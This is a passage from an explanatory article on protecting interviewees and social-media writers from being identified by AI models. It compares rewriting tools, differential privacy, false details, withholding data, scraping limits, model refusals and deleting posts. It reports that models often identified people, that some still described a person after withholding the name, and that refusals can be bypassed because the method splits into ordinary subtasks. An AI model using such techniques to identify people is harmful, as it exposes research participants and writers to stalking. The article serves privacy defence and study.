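| DP-MLM, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59% |

AURA seems to protect people better than the loop mainly because it looks for more kinds of clue. When the researchers limited AURA to the loop's eight attributes and used the same model for both, agents identified about as many people with either method. AURA still kept slightly more research content, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

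DP-MLM applies differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit how much the output can reveal about the input. It replaces words at random and guarantees that changing one original word would alter the probability of any replacement by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more randomness. At ε = 10, the strongest privacy setting tested, that factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee for any single word. Even at this setting, the output lost all the research content that the researchers measured.

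Publishers can also replace true details with false ones. In Wen and Li's tests, this roughly halved the agents' average accuracy. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make a dataset less useful for research, and they could lead a searcher to someone who was never interviewed.

None of these methods protects a released text from future models, and a publisher can't recall a file that others have downloaded. The AURA paper therefore advises publishers to test their data against several models before release and to tell participants about the remaining risk. Li points out that Anthropic's interviewer had assured some participants that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you".

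The safest choice is not to release the data. Lermen and colleagues withheld both their data and their matching code, and Wen and Li plan a service that would let other researchers run tests without seeing the transcripts. Withholding data protects every participant, including people whose unusual lives may identify them even after their text is rewritten, but it makes the results harder to check.

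### Limits on bulk access, and refusals

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms could limit how quickly software can request users' posts, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports, but they did not test these measures. Such limits should make it harder to search tens of thousands of accounts for a match, but would do little for someone whose stalker copies a single profile by hand. The limits would also affect legitimate researchers who study platforms. They would not protect posts that people have already archived, including the Reddit comments in PersonalReddit, which were in several public collections.

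Developers can train or instruct their models not to identify people. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and one version of GPT-5.6 no longer named anyone correctly, but Llama 4 Maverick was as accurate as before. In the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had appeared in its search results 37% of the time. In 58% of the cases where the name was withheld, the answer still described the person, for example by job and institution, which could be enough for someone else to identify them.

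Someone who wants to identify people would leave that instruction out, so the protection would have to be part of the model or the service. This protection is currently weak. None of the three commercial models refused in the AURA tests, and Desai and colleagues also saw few refusals. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop their method, because it consists of ordinary tasks such as summarising profiles and ranking candidates. Developers also have no control over an open model running on someone else's computer.

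Stricter refusals would also make it harder for writers to protect themselves, because the loop of guessing and rewriting needs a model's guesses. If a model refused every request to infer personal traits, the principal in Cape Town could not use it to find revealing words such as "yebo".

### Deleting old posts

Deleting old posts gives writers only limited protection, because it doesn't change what a model has already learned from them. During training, each text changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The finished model uses these weights and doesn't look up the original page. To remove the information, the developer would have to retrain or otherwise alter the model.

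In Wen and Li's experiments, two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, sometimes searched for the right person's name before it had appeared in any search result. With web search turned off, they still correctly identified about 80% of those people, but only 18–25% of the people whose names they had originally found through search. Deleting the pages would probably do more for this second group, as long as no archive had kept a copy. It could also keep the posts out of future models' training data.
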